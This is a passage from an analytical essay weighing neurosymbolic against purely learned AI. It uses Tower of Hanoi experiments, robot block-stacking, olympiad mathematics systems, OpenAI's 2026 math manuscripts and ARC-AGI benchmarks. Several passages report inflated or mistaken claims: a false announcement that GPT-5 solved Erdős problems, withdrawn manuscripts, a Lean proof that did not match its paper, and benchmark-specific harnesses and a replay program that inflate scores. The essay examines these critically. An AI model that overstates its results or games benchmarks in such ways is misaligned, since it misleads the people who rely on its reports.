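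Length can't explain that contrast. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require searching among many possible moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web and the models may have seen few of them in training. If familiarity makes that much difference, the models fall short of the general rule-following that Marcus has in mind.

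### Writing the rule and following it

The *Comment* also reports that models do much better when they can answer with code. In a preliminary test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models were asked for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses a widely shared critique called "The illusion of the illusion" as an error-ridden joke written by an AI. The *Comment* originally had that title, and its first version listed Claude Opus as an author. But its claim about code is still plausible because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

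Shojaee and colleagues agree that the standard programs are probably in the training data. They compare using these programs to using software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

This is a fair reason to forbid code in their test, but the programs still matter for Marcus's question. A Tower of Hanoi program is a rule with a variable in it, and it works for any number of disks. The models could therefore write down the general rule, even if they had memorised it, but could not carry it out by hand for 255 moves. The binary-copying network could do neither. (Whether a model that runs its own programs counts as a neurosymbolic system is a separate dispute.)

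These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the exact number of disks at which the older models failed is out of date.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, attacked the accumulation of errors directly. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and made no mistakes. The LLM was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning. MAKER works like this:

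1. An ordinary program sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results.
3. The program throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It also rejects positions that don't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.
4. The program asks again until one answer is three votes ahead of every other answer. It then passes the new position to a fresh copy of the prompt.

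The strategy alternates between two instructions. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

Voting is powerful because it makes errors rarer at every step. Suppose the model is right with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

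*P* = [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With an error rate of 1 in 500, a single vote per step would almost never solve the 20-disk puzzle. Requiring a two-vote lead would solve it about 1.5% of the time, and a three-vote lead about 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which wasn't quite true. One step took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some of the wrong replies the model treated the first disk in a list as the top one. Symbolic software would not make this mistake, because "top disk" would always refer to the last item in the list. Voting corrected the error only because the right answer was still the most common one.

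The models Apple tested did no better when given the algorithm, but MAKER succeeded when given one. The experiments used different models, so the comparison isn't exact. The most likely explanation is that each MAKER call started with a short prompt, while the models in Apple's experiment had to keep track of hundreds of their own earlier moves. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per step stayed about the same as they added disks. This suggests that the length of the text, more than the size of the puzzle, made the models Apple tested less reliable.

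People supplied a lot of what made MAKER work, including the division into steps, the strategy, the votes and the stored position. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a conventional program could solve the puzzle. They distinguish insight, coming up with a plan, from execution, and they tested only execution, although the strategy they supplied was the one LLMs most often generated themselves. Marcus could reasonably call MAKER a hybrid, since ordinary software holds the current position and the network only computes the next one. But most of that software is general-purpose, and the knowledge about the Tower of Hanoi is in the prompt and the format check.

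A preliminary version of MAKER relies less on people for the plan. LLM calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and other calls vote on the proposals. Meyerson and colleagues tried it on multiplication, which has long been difficult for language models. In 2022, Marcus had pointed out that Minerva, then a leading mathematical model, struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. With this version of MAKER, GPT-4.1 mini multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy.

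### Robots stacking blocks

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a neurosymbolic system with a learned one on a task in which a simulated robot arm had to move blocks between three platforms under the Tower of Hanoi rules. The learned system was π0, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs arm movements.

The Tufts University researchers trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations. One version received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received the correct plan one instruction at a time. In the hybrid, a symbolic planner chose the moves and small neural networks carried them out.

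| Task | Hybrid | VLA with one command | VLA with the correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Marcus treats these results as a vindication of Apple's paper and as evidence for hybrids. The three-block result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the success rates for single moves, in the first row of the table, nearly explain it. Three blocks take seven moves. A robot that completes each move 87% of the time will complete all seven about 38% of the time (0.87⁷), and one that completes each move 99% of the time will complete all seven about 93% of the time. The hybrid was simply better at picking up blocks and putting them down. Duggan and colleagues also report that the VLA failed mostly because its movements were inaccurate, not because it did things in the wrong order,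 and π0 never finished the puzzle even with a perfect plan.

The four-block result is better evidence. If each of the fifteen moves succeeded 87% of the time, the robot would still solve the puzzle in about 12% of attempts, but neither version of π0 finished once. Both seemed to carry out the three-block solution, which begins by moving the smallest block to the right-hand platform. With four blocks, the smallest block has to go to the middle platform first. The version with the correct plan made this mistake even though its instruction named the middle platform.

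### What the hybrid was given

Duggan and colleagues say that the hybrid learned the rules of the task from 50 demonstrations of stacking, without anyone writing them in. Lorang, Lu and colleagues describe the method in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025). A person names the skill in each demonstration and marks which pictures show the same arrangement of blocks. This produces a map of arrangements, with arrows for the moves between them. A solver then looks for the simplest set of rules that would generate exactly this map. For the Tower of Hanoi, one such rule might be "block *x* can go on block *y* if both are uncovered and *x* is smaller than *y*". The rule contains variables, so it works for four blocks as well as three.

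This is a good example of what Marcus wants from a hybrid, but people contributed more than the phrase "learned from demonstrations" suggests. The solver assumes the map is complete and correct, so it treats any move without an arrow as forbidden. Nothing physical stops a robot from putting a large block on a small one, so the hybrid could learn the rule against it only because its map showed which moves were allowed. π0 never received the map.

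The hybrid planned with Metric-FF, an existing general-purpose program. The researchers also trained a separate detector to locate the blocks, and set up the system so that each movement network received positions only for the blocks relevant to its task, measured from the robot's hand. These choices probably explain much of the hybrid's accuracy on single moves.

There may also have been a problem with π0's training, because the official software applied a conversion intended for a different kind of movement data, and Duggan and colleagues left it on. They report that switching it off didn't change the overall pattern.

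The extra training of π0 took more than a day and a half and used 65 to 69 megajoules of energy, depending on the version. The hybrid trained in 34 minutes and used 0.85 megajoules, or about 1% as much, according to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*. These figures leave out π0's original training, which would make the gap larger, although that training also serves many other tasks. They also leave out the work of labelling the hybrid's demonstrations. The absolute saving was small, since 69 megajoules is about 19 kilowatt-hours. In use, the hybrid needed about 0.8 kilojoules for each three-block attempt, compared with 8 for π0, and ran without a graphics chip.

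Duggan and colleagues tested planning separately by giving three models the rules, along with pictures of the start and the goal. GPT-5 produced the shortest possible plan in 42 of 50 attempts and an invalid plan in the other eight. Two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. So by 2025 a general-purpose model could usually plan a short game without special training, though a symbolic planner with the right rules would not have produced the invalid plans.

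Other hybrids show smaller gains. *NS-VLA* (2026) adds a symbolic plan to a learned robot model and tracks which step the robot has reached. On a real arm, it raised the success rate from 40% to 60% over 100 trials. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (2026), Chavan, Shi and colleagues still describe VLA models as brittle in long procedures, and add explicit task graphs and a memory of completed steps. For now, such additions are a sensible way to make robots more reliable. These results don't show whether larger VLA models will still need them, and the Tufts study can't show this either, because it tested π0 at only one size.

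## Olympiad mathematics: from symbolic engines to language models

In the Tufts robot, a symbolic program made the plan and neural networks carried it out. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) instead uses a neural network to suggest ideas and a symbolic program to do the reasoning. It solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for students under 20. Contestants write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

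### AlphaGeometry

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe a loop with three steps:

1. A deduction engine starts from the facts given in the problem and derives everything it can from its rules.
2. If the statement to be proved is among the results, the program stops.
3. Otherwise a language model proposes a new point, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again with that point in the diagram.

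Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine finds no proof using only A, B and C, so the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, because AB = AC, BD = CD, and they share the side AD. Their angles at B and C are therefore equal. Since D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

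The engine uses geometric rules written by people, and it also does algebra with angles and lengths. For example, it derives *b* = *d* from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, since *b* and *d* both equal (*a* + *c*)/2.

Choosing the new point is the hard part, since there are infinitely many candidates. Earlier programs chose it using hand-written rules of thumb. AlphaGeometry's model learned from problems that the researchers generated without using any human proofs. A program drew nearly a billion random sets of premises, and the engine derived what followed from each. For every result, the program traced which premises the proof needed. In one case, the engine derived that the line HA is perpendicular to BC. The proof used two points, D and E, that aren't needed to state the theorem, so the example taught the model to add them. The process produced 100 million different theorems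 with proofs, of which 9 million involved added points.

The test set consisted of 30 IMO problems, which people had translated into a special geometry language.

| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic procedure and the previous best | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
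| Engine, with AlphaGeometry's model | 25 |

The learned model thus raised the engine's total from 14 problems to 25, seven more than the hand-written rules achieved. Later work makes the advantage of learning look smaller. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports a purely symbolic system at silver-medal level, and a combination of Wu's method with AlphaGeometry that solved 27 problems. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random also solved 25 problems, and that better hand-written rules solved 28. The programs may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that random points would have worked equally well inside AlphaGeometry, but it suggests that a good engine with many guesses needs less learned guidance than the 2024 results implied. Learning may still help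 with the hardest problems. TongGeometry, the system in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), solved all 30, and its learned estimate of which positions were promising was instrumental in solving the two most difficult.

The first AlphaGeometry was also limited by its geometry language, which could express only 66% of the IMO geometry problems set since 2000. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that extending the language raised this to 88%, and that the share of problems solved rose from 54% to 84%. The first version had therefore solved about 82% of the problems it could express. If the newly expressible problems were no harder than the rest, the wider language alone would have raised the share solved to about 72%, which is 18 of the 30 percentage points gained. The other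 12 would have come from a better language model, search, engine and training data.

### AlphaProof and Lean

AlphaGeometry's engine cannot solve problems in algebra or number theory. Lean, by contrast, is a programming language in which people can state and prove theorems from most of mathematics. A user builds a proof with commands called tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks that the finished proof is valid.

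One way to prove that for every number *n* there is a larger prime is to define *p* as the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of all numbers from 1 to *n*. This *p* must be larger than *n*, because otherwise it would divide both *n*! and *n*! + 1, and therefore also their difference, 1, which is impossible. Like the midpoint in the triangle, *p* appears nowhere in the theorem. Lean can check this proof, but a person or another program has to come up with *n*! + 1.

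*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems. AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is a tactic, and each move subtracts one point, which favours short proofs. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left, and these estimates guide a tree search like AlphaZero's.

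AlphaZero started from random play, whereas AlphaProof's network first trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs written by people. After that, AlphaProof learned from its own attempts, using Lean to check which ones had succeeded.

AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. It correctly translated only 60% of a test set of 50 IMO problems. But a mistranslated problem is still useful for practice, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it. Such mistakes would have been more harmful in Cyc, where a mistranslated sentence would have put a false assertion into the knowledge base.

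The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, and the main reinforcement learning another 80,000. Together they would have taken one chip nearly 500 years. AlphaProof could also use more computation on a single hard problem by generating hundreds of thousands of variants and training on them. On past IMO problems outside geometry, it solved 33% with an average of two TPU-minutes per problem and 58% with 500 TPU-days, or 360,000 times as much. More computation kept improving the results, as Sutton would expect, but the gains required very large increases.

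At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Independent judges gave AlphaProof's three solutions full marks. The two systems' combined score was 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

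Human contestants had nine hours in total, while AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved. Experts translated the non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, though in a side experiment the automatic translator correctly handled all three problems that AlphaProof solved. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and for each of these Gemini, a general language model, proposed 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 98–99% of the wrong candidates on two problems, but only 7% on the hardest.

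### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit and without Lean or a geometry engine. IMO coordinators graded the answers from Google's model, while OpenAI had former medallists grade those from its own. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and two members of its team described this to Scientific American as a step towards models that don't make things up when they are stuck.

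General-purpose training had replaced the symbolic solver for olympiad problems. The change was so quick that the paper by Hubert and colleagues, published in November 2025, still describes the IMO as out of reach for LLMs. But neither company has fully explained how it trained its model, so symbolic software may have helped during training.

The reports from the 2026 contest are harder to assess. Huawei and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu both announced perfect scores in July, according to an AFP report in NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. Xiaohongshu said that it had sent its answers to the IMO organisers for grading and that nobody had intervened while the model was working. But AFP's scores for the models come from the companies, and it cites the official scoreboard only for the human contestants, seven of whom got full marks. Deedy Das, a partner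 at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tested four other models on the problems and reported 42 points for each, but his test was unofficial and so is even weaker evidence.

### Why formal checking came back

Research proofs are harder to grade than olympiad proofs because there is no known solution to compare them with, and often only a few specialists can judge them. OpenAI ran into this in February 2026, when it tried ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. Its report, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), notes that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose having LLMs write their proofs in Lean because LLMs are otherwise too unreliable for mathematicians to trust.

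In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, with Lean versions of all the proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean proofs contained no "sorry", the word that marks a gap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* acknowledges that staff helped with the Lean versions, but the mathematical arguments came from the model. In September, an unreleased model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that the solution took about 88 hours to find and 17 hours to put into Lean and check.

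On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems and used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The ratio of families to problems, about 9%, is not a success rate, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it judged significant, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

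Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean is good at catching sign errors that break an argument. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

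By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

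### What a Lean proof leaves open

The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to compute approximate answers even slightly better than those current methods give. The proof has a Lean certificate, so Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he is "pretty sure" it is valid. But the day after the release, almost nobody understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the text unclear and full of references to earlier work with no explanation of their relevance. Such a proof settles whether the conjecture is true, but it gives mathematicians few ideas they can use elsewhere until somebody understands how it works.

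People also have to make sure that Lean has checked the right thing. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof supports the result but not the argument in the paper.

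Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that the maintainer of a well-known problem list had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. Those proofs could have passed Lean's checks, and the announcement would still have been false.

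Human review therefore continues even where a Lean proof exists. In late October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that the company had a Lean version one day after the disproof, and that three specialists would still lead an outside review. OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It has not released the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced it is correct.

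### Do these systems vindicate Marcus?

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus counts AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof among the successes of neurosymbolic AI. Both fit the label, but symbolic software can either supply steps of the reasoning, as a solver does, or only check steps that come from somewhere else, as a verifier does.

| System | What people built by hand | What the network learned | Job of the symbolic software |
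|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Geometry rules, algebra, the problem language, the generator of random problems | Which points to add | Solver |
| AlphaProof | Lean, Mathlib, the tree search, about 100 extra theorems | Which tactics to try and how far a proof is from finished | Mostly verifier, partly solver |
| 2025 gold-medal models | No symbolic engine used in the contest | How to write the whole proof | None in the contest |
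| OpenAI's 2026 manuscripts | Lean and its library | How to find the arguments | Verifier, for those with Lean proofs |

AlphaGeometry is the best example in support of Marcus's position. Its symbolic engine carries out every deduction, and later successes with random points and hand-written rules show how much hand-built geometry can achieve.

AlphaProof is a less clear case. Some of Lean's tactics automate parts of a proof, such as simple inequalities, and Mathlib is a large store of human knowledge. But the network has to choose the tactics, and it learned to do so mainly from whether its attempts succeeded. This is the learning from experience that Sutton asks for, though AlphaProof's start from human text and human proofs fits his view less well.

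The 2025 results count against the stronger claim that reliable reasoning of this kind needs a symbolic solver. General-purpose models beat the hybrid's 2024 score in far less time and without needing the problems translated. Marcus could reply that such models still make mistakes, and OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts are evidence for this. Those mistakes are a good reason to use the kind of hybrid that Belle and Marcus recommend where trust matters, but its symbolic part can be a checker rather than a solver. The argument in the Unique Games manuscript doesn't depend on Lean, but without Lean's check mathematicians would have little reason yet to believe it.

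## ARC-AGI: puzzles designed to need more than scale

AlphaProof practised on 80 million Lean statements. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill gained from so much practice is weak evidence of intelligence. He released a set of puzzles alongside the paper, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on the others should help very little. AI systems did badly on them for about five years, but the best models now solve nearly all of them.

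### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His full formula has more terms, but the central idea is a ratio:

intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalising to the new task ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

By this definition, a chess program that became strong after 1,000 games would be more intelligent than AlphaZero, which needed 44 million. Deep Blue would also get little credit, because its developers hand-coded about 8,000 chess features. So Chollet discounts both hand-built knowledge and training on a huge scale.

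A test that compares people and machines fairly should assume only what nearly everyone knows. Chollet borrowed a list of such knowledge, called core knowledge, from developmental psychology. It covers objects (they persist and move as wholes), number (counting and comparing small quantities), space (symmetry, inside and outside) and agents (some things pursue goals). Marcus's core of space, time and causality looks similar, but he proposed building it into AI systems. Puzzle designers use Chollet's list to decide what knowledge they may assume, and a system is free to learn all of it.

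### One puzzle, several methods

A real ARC puzzle is a coloured grid of up to 30 by 30 cells, but a single row is enough to show the idea. The letters stand for colours and the dots for empty cells.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R R R · B · · | R R R · · · · |
| Example 2 | · G G · Y Y Y | · · · · Y Y Y |
| Test | P · · B B · · | ? |

Most people see bars of colour, notice that only the longest one survives, and answer · · · B B · ·.

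A program search starts from a list of operations that somebody has written, such as "find the bars", "pick the largest" and "delete everything else". It combines them into short programs and keeps those that reproduce every example:

- "Keep the leftmost bar" works for example 1 but fails on example 2.
- "Delete single cells" also fails on example 2, because it leaves the green bar.
- "Keep the largest bar" works for both.
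- "Keep bars of exactly three cells" works for both too, but would leave the test row empty.

Between the last two rules, such programs usually prefer the shorter one, which counts against the fourth because it needs an extra number. The number of combinations is a harder problem. With 50 operations, there are about 16 billion possible six-step programs (50⁶). Chollet proposed using a neural network to guide the search by guessing which operations are promising. If it narrowed every choice to five operations, only 15,625 programs would remain. AlphaZero similarly uses a neural network to guide its search.

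An LLM receives the grids as digits, so example 1 might read 2220100 → 2220000. Without extra reasoning, it predicts the answer token by token. A reasoning model can write down a possible rule, check it against the examples, and try another if it fails. It can also write the rule as a short program, run it, and correct it if the output is wrong. Neither method requires a person to supply the list of operations.

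Another option is test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights for each new puzzle. Swapping red and blue throughout example 1 gives another valid example of the same rule. The training program makes many such variants and briefly trains the network on them before the network produces its answer.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Hand-built search was the first approach to the puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop to run contests and test models. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and most entrants used that approach for the next three years. LLMs became far larger over the same period but made little progress on the puzzles. As of March 2026, according to the foundation, even the newest LLMs did poorly without extra reasoning.

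Scores then rose sharply with two methods that use more computation on each puzzle. The prize winner in the foundation's 2024 contest scored 53.5% with test-time training. Another team scored 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it did not publish its code. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. LLMs that write programs also improved. SOAR, which won a 2025 paper award from ARC Prize, trains an LLM on records of its own searches for programs. It solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-designed list of operations.

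ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won that year's contest with 24%, using test-time training and many generated puzzles. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

A network designed around grids can also do well on the first version of ARC-AGI. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a 75-million-parameter transformer that keeps track of rows and columns and trains only on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip, which costs about $13 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

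| Method | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over hand-written operations | 2020 winner | about 20% | – | Contest |
| Test-time training | 2024 prize winner | 53.5% | – | Contest |
| Test-time training with generated puzzles | NVARC, 2025 | – | 24% | Contest |
| LLM that writes and refines programs | SOAR, 2025 | up to 52% | – | Developers |
| Small network designed for grids | Cognizant, 2026 | about 76% | about 17% | Developers |
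| General-purpose reasoning model | GPT-6.2, 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | ARC Prize |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. But Cognizant's network loses nearly 60 points between the two versions, while GPT-6.2 loses fewer than three. Designing a network for grids seems to let it learn simple rules with few resources, but helps much less when a puzzle combines several rules.

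### AlexNot: search without a neural network

AlexNot (2026) is an attempt to see how far symbolic methods can go alone. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe how it looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. In the puzzle above, "keep the largest bar" is a much shorter description than a list of every output cell. AlexNot penalises each candidate program for errors and length, then uses an evolutionary search to keep the good candidates and vary them. Pattern-matchers based on core knowledge steer the search towards promising changes.

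AlexNot's developers report that it solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. Case and Danger say this score is comparable to those of the three best contest entries of 2025, at less than one five-thousandth of the cost, which implies that those entries cost about 18 cents or more per puzzle. The score comparison somewhat favors AlexNot, because the contest entries were scored on private puzzles that their developers had never seen.

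They also combined AlexNot with NVARC's neural solver and report 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC alone had won with 24%, though possibly on a different set of puzzles. If the gain is real, AlexNot must have solved some puzzles that the network missed, as Marcus would expect of a hybrid.

AlexNot also shows how much knowledge people still have to supply. Its developers in effect turned Chollet's list of core knowledge into code, and those hand-written priors helped the search find good programs. This knowledge is far more general than a chess feature or one of Cyc's assertions, but it is still hand-built. Case and Danger see their low costs as a reason to make systems more symbolic than they are now, though they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

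### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first is an easy introduction. The games contain no letters, digits or familiar conventions such as green for "go".

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a fairly efficient person finished a level in *h* actions and the AI system took *a*, the score for that level is

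*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning between actions does not count as an action. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted it if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on this rule, so the figure is not an average person's score.

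The squared penalty is meant to discourage trial and error, which can solve many levels. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, tested a program with no learning on six games from an early version of the benchmark. The program built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that led from one to another. Ordinary software is good at keeping accurate records of what has been tried, and the program used its map to explore systematically. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than the best LLM agents of the time.

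At the launch, the best LLM scored 0.5%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports later scores of 1.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Two weeks after Sol, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

### Astra's two scores

In September, ARC Prize published two very different results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same private games. The difference came from the harness, the ordinary software that passes information to a model and carries out the actions it chooses.

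The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It discards a model's hidden reasoning between moves and carries forward only the notes the model saves, so hundreds of turns into a game the model has to rely on those notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it summarizes the earlier part, a step called compaction.

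ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for several amounts of reasoning, including these:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The private set used for these tests has 55 games, so the best Standard run cost about $475 per game and the best Adapter run about $340. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

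With the Adapter, Astra did better with reasoning set to "none" than it did at maximum in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws attention to this, but its headline goes too far. Sol had scored 7.8% under the official test, so Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness already reflects a much better model. Nor were the extra features enough for the older model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3% in OpenAI's own run with retained reasoning and compaction. (This may not be directly comparable with the 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold gain, whereas going from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly fivefold.)

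The Adapter is hand-built, but it gives Astra only a better memory, not rules, strategies or facts about the games. Its effect is good evidence that structure outside a model can matter a great deal, but little evidence for symbolic reasoning in particular, since the Adapter mostly preserves the network's own reasoning. One could also argue that the Standard harness takes away a memory that human players have of why they made their last move.

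Harnesses with more specific help are less dependable. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that such help does not carry over to unseen games. But the game with the 97.1% score was not one of the three the researchers had worked from, which suggests that the help carries over to some unseen games and not to others.

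Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not a harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. For this reason, other claims need care, such as the 99.95% that Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for AI agents, reports for Opus 5 with its own harness. The foundation excludes scores on public games from its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

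### Symbols that nobody built in

Astra's notes are relevant to the old argument between Marcus and LeCun. During the games, the model invented a compact notation for objects, positions and plans. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stood for coloured mechanisms on the screen. ARC Prize describes such notes as symbolic world models.

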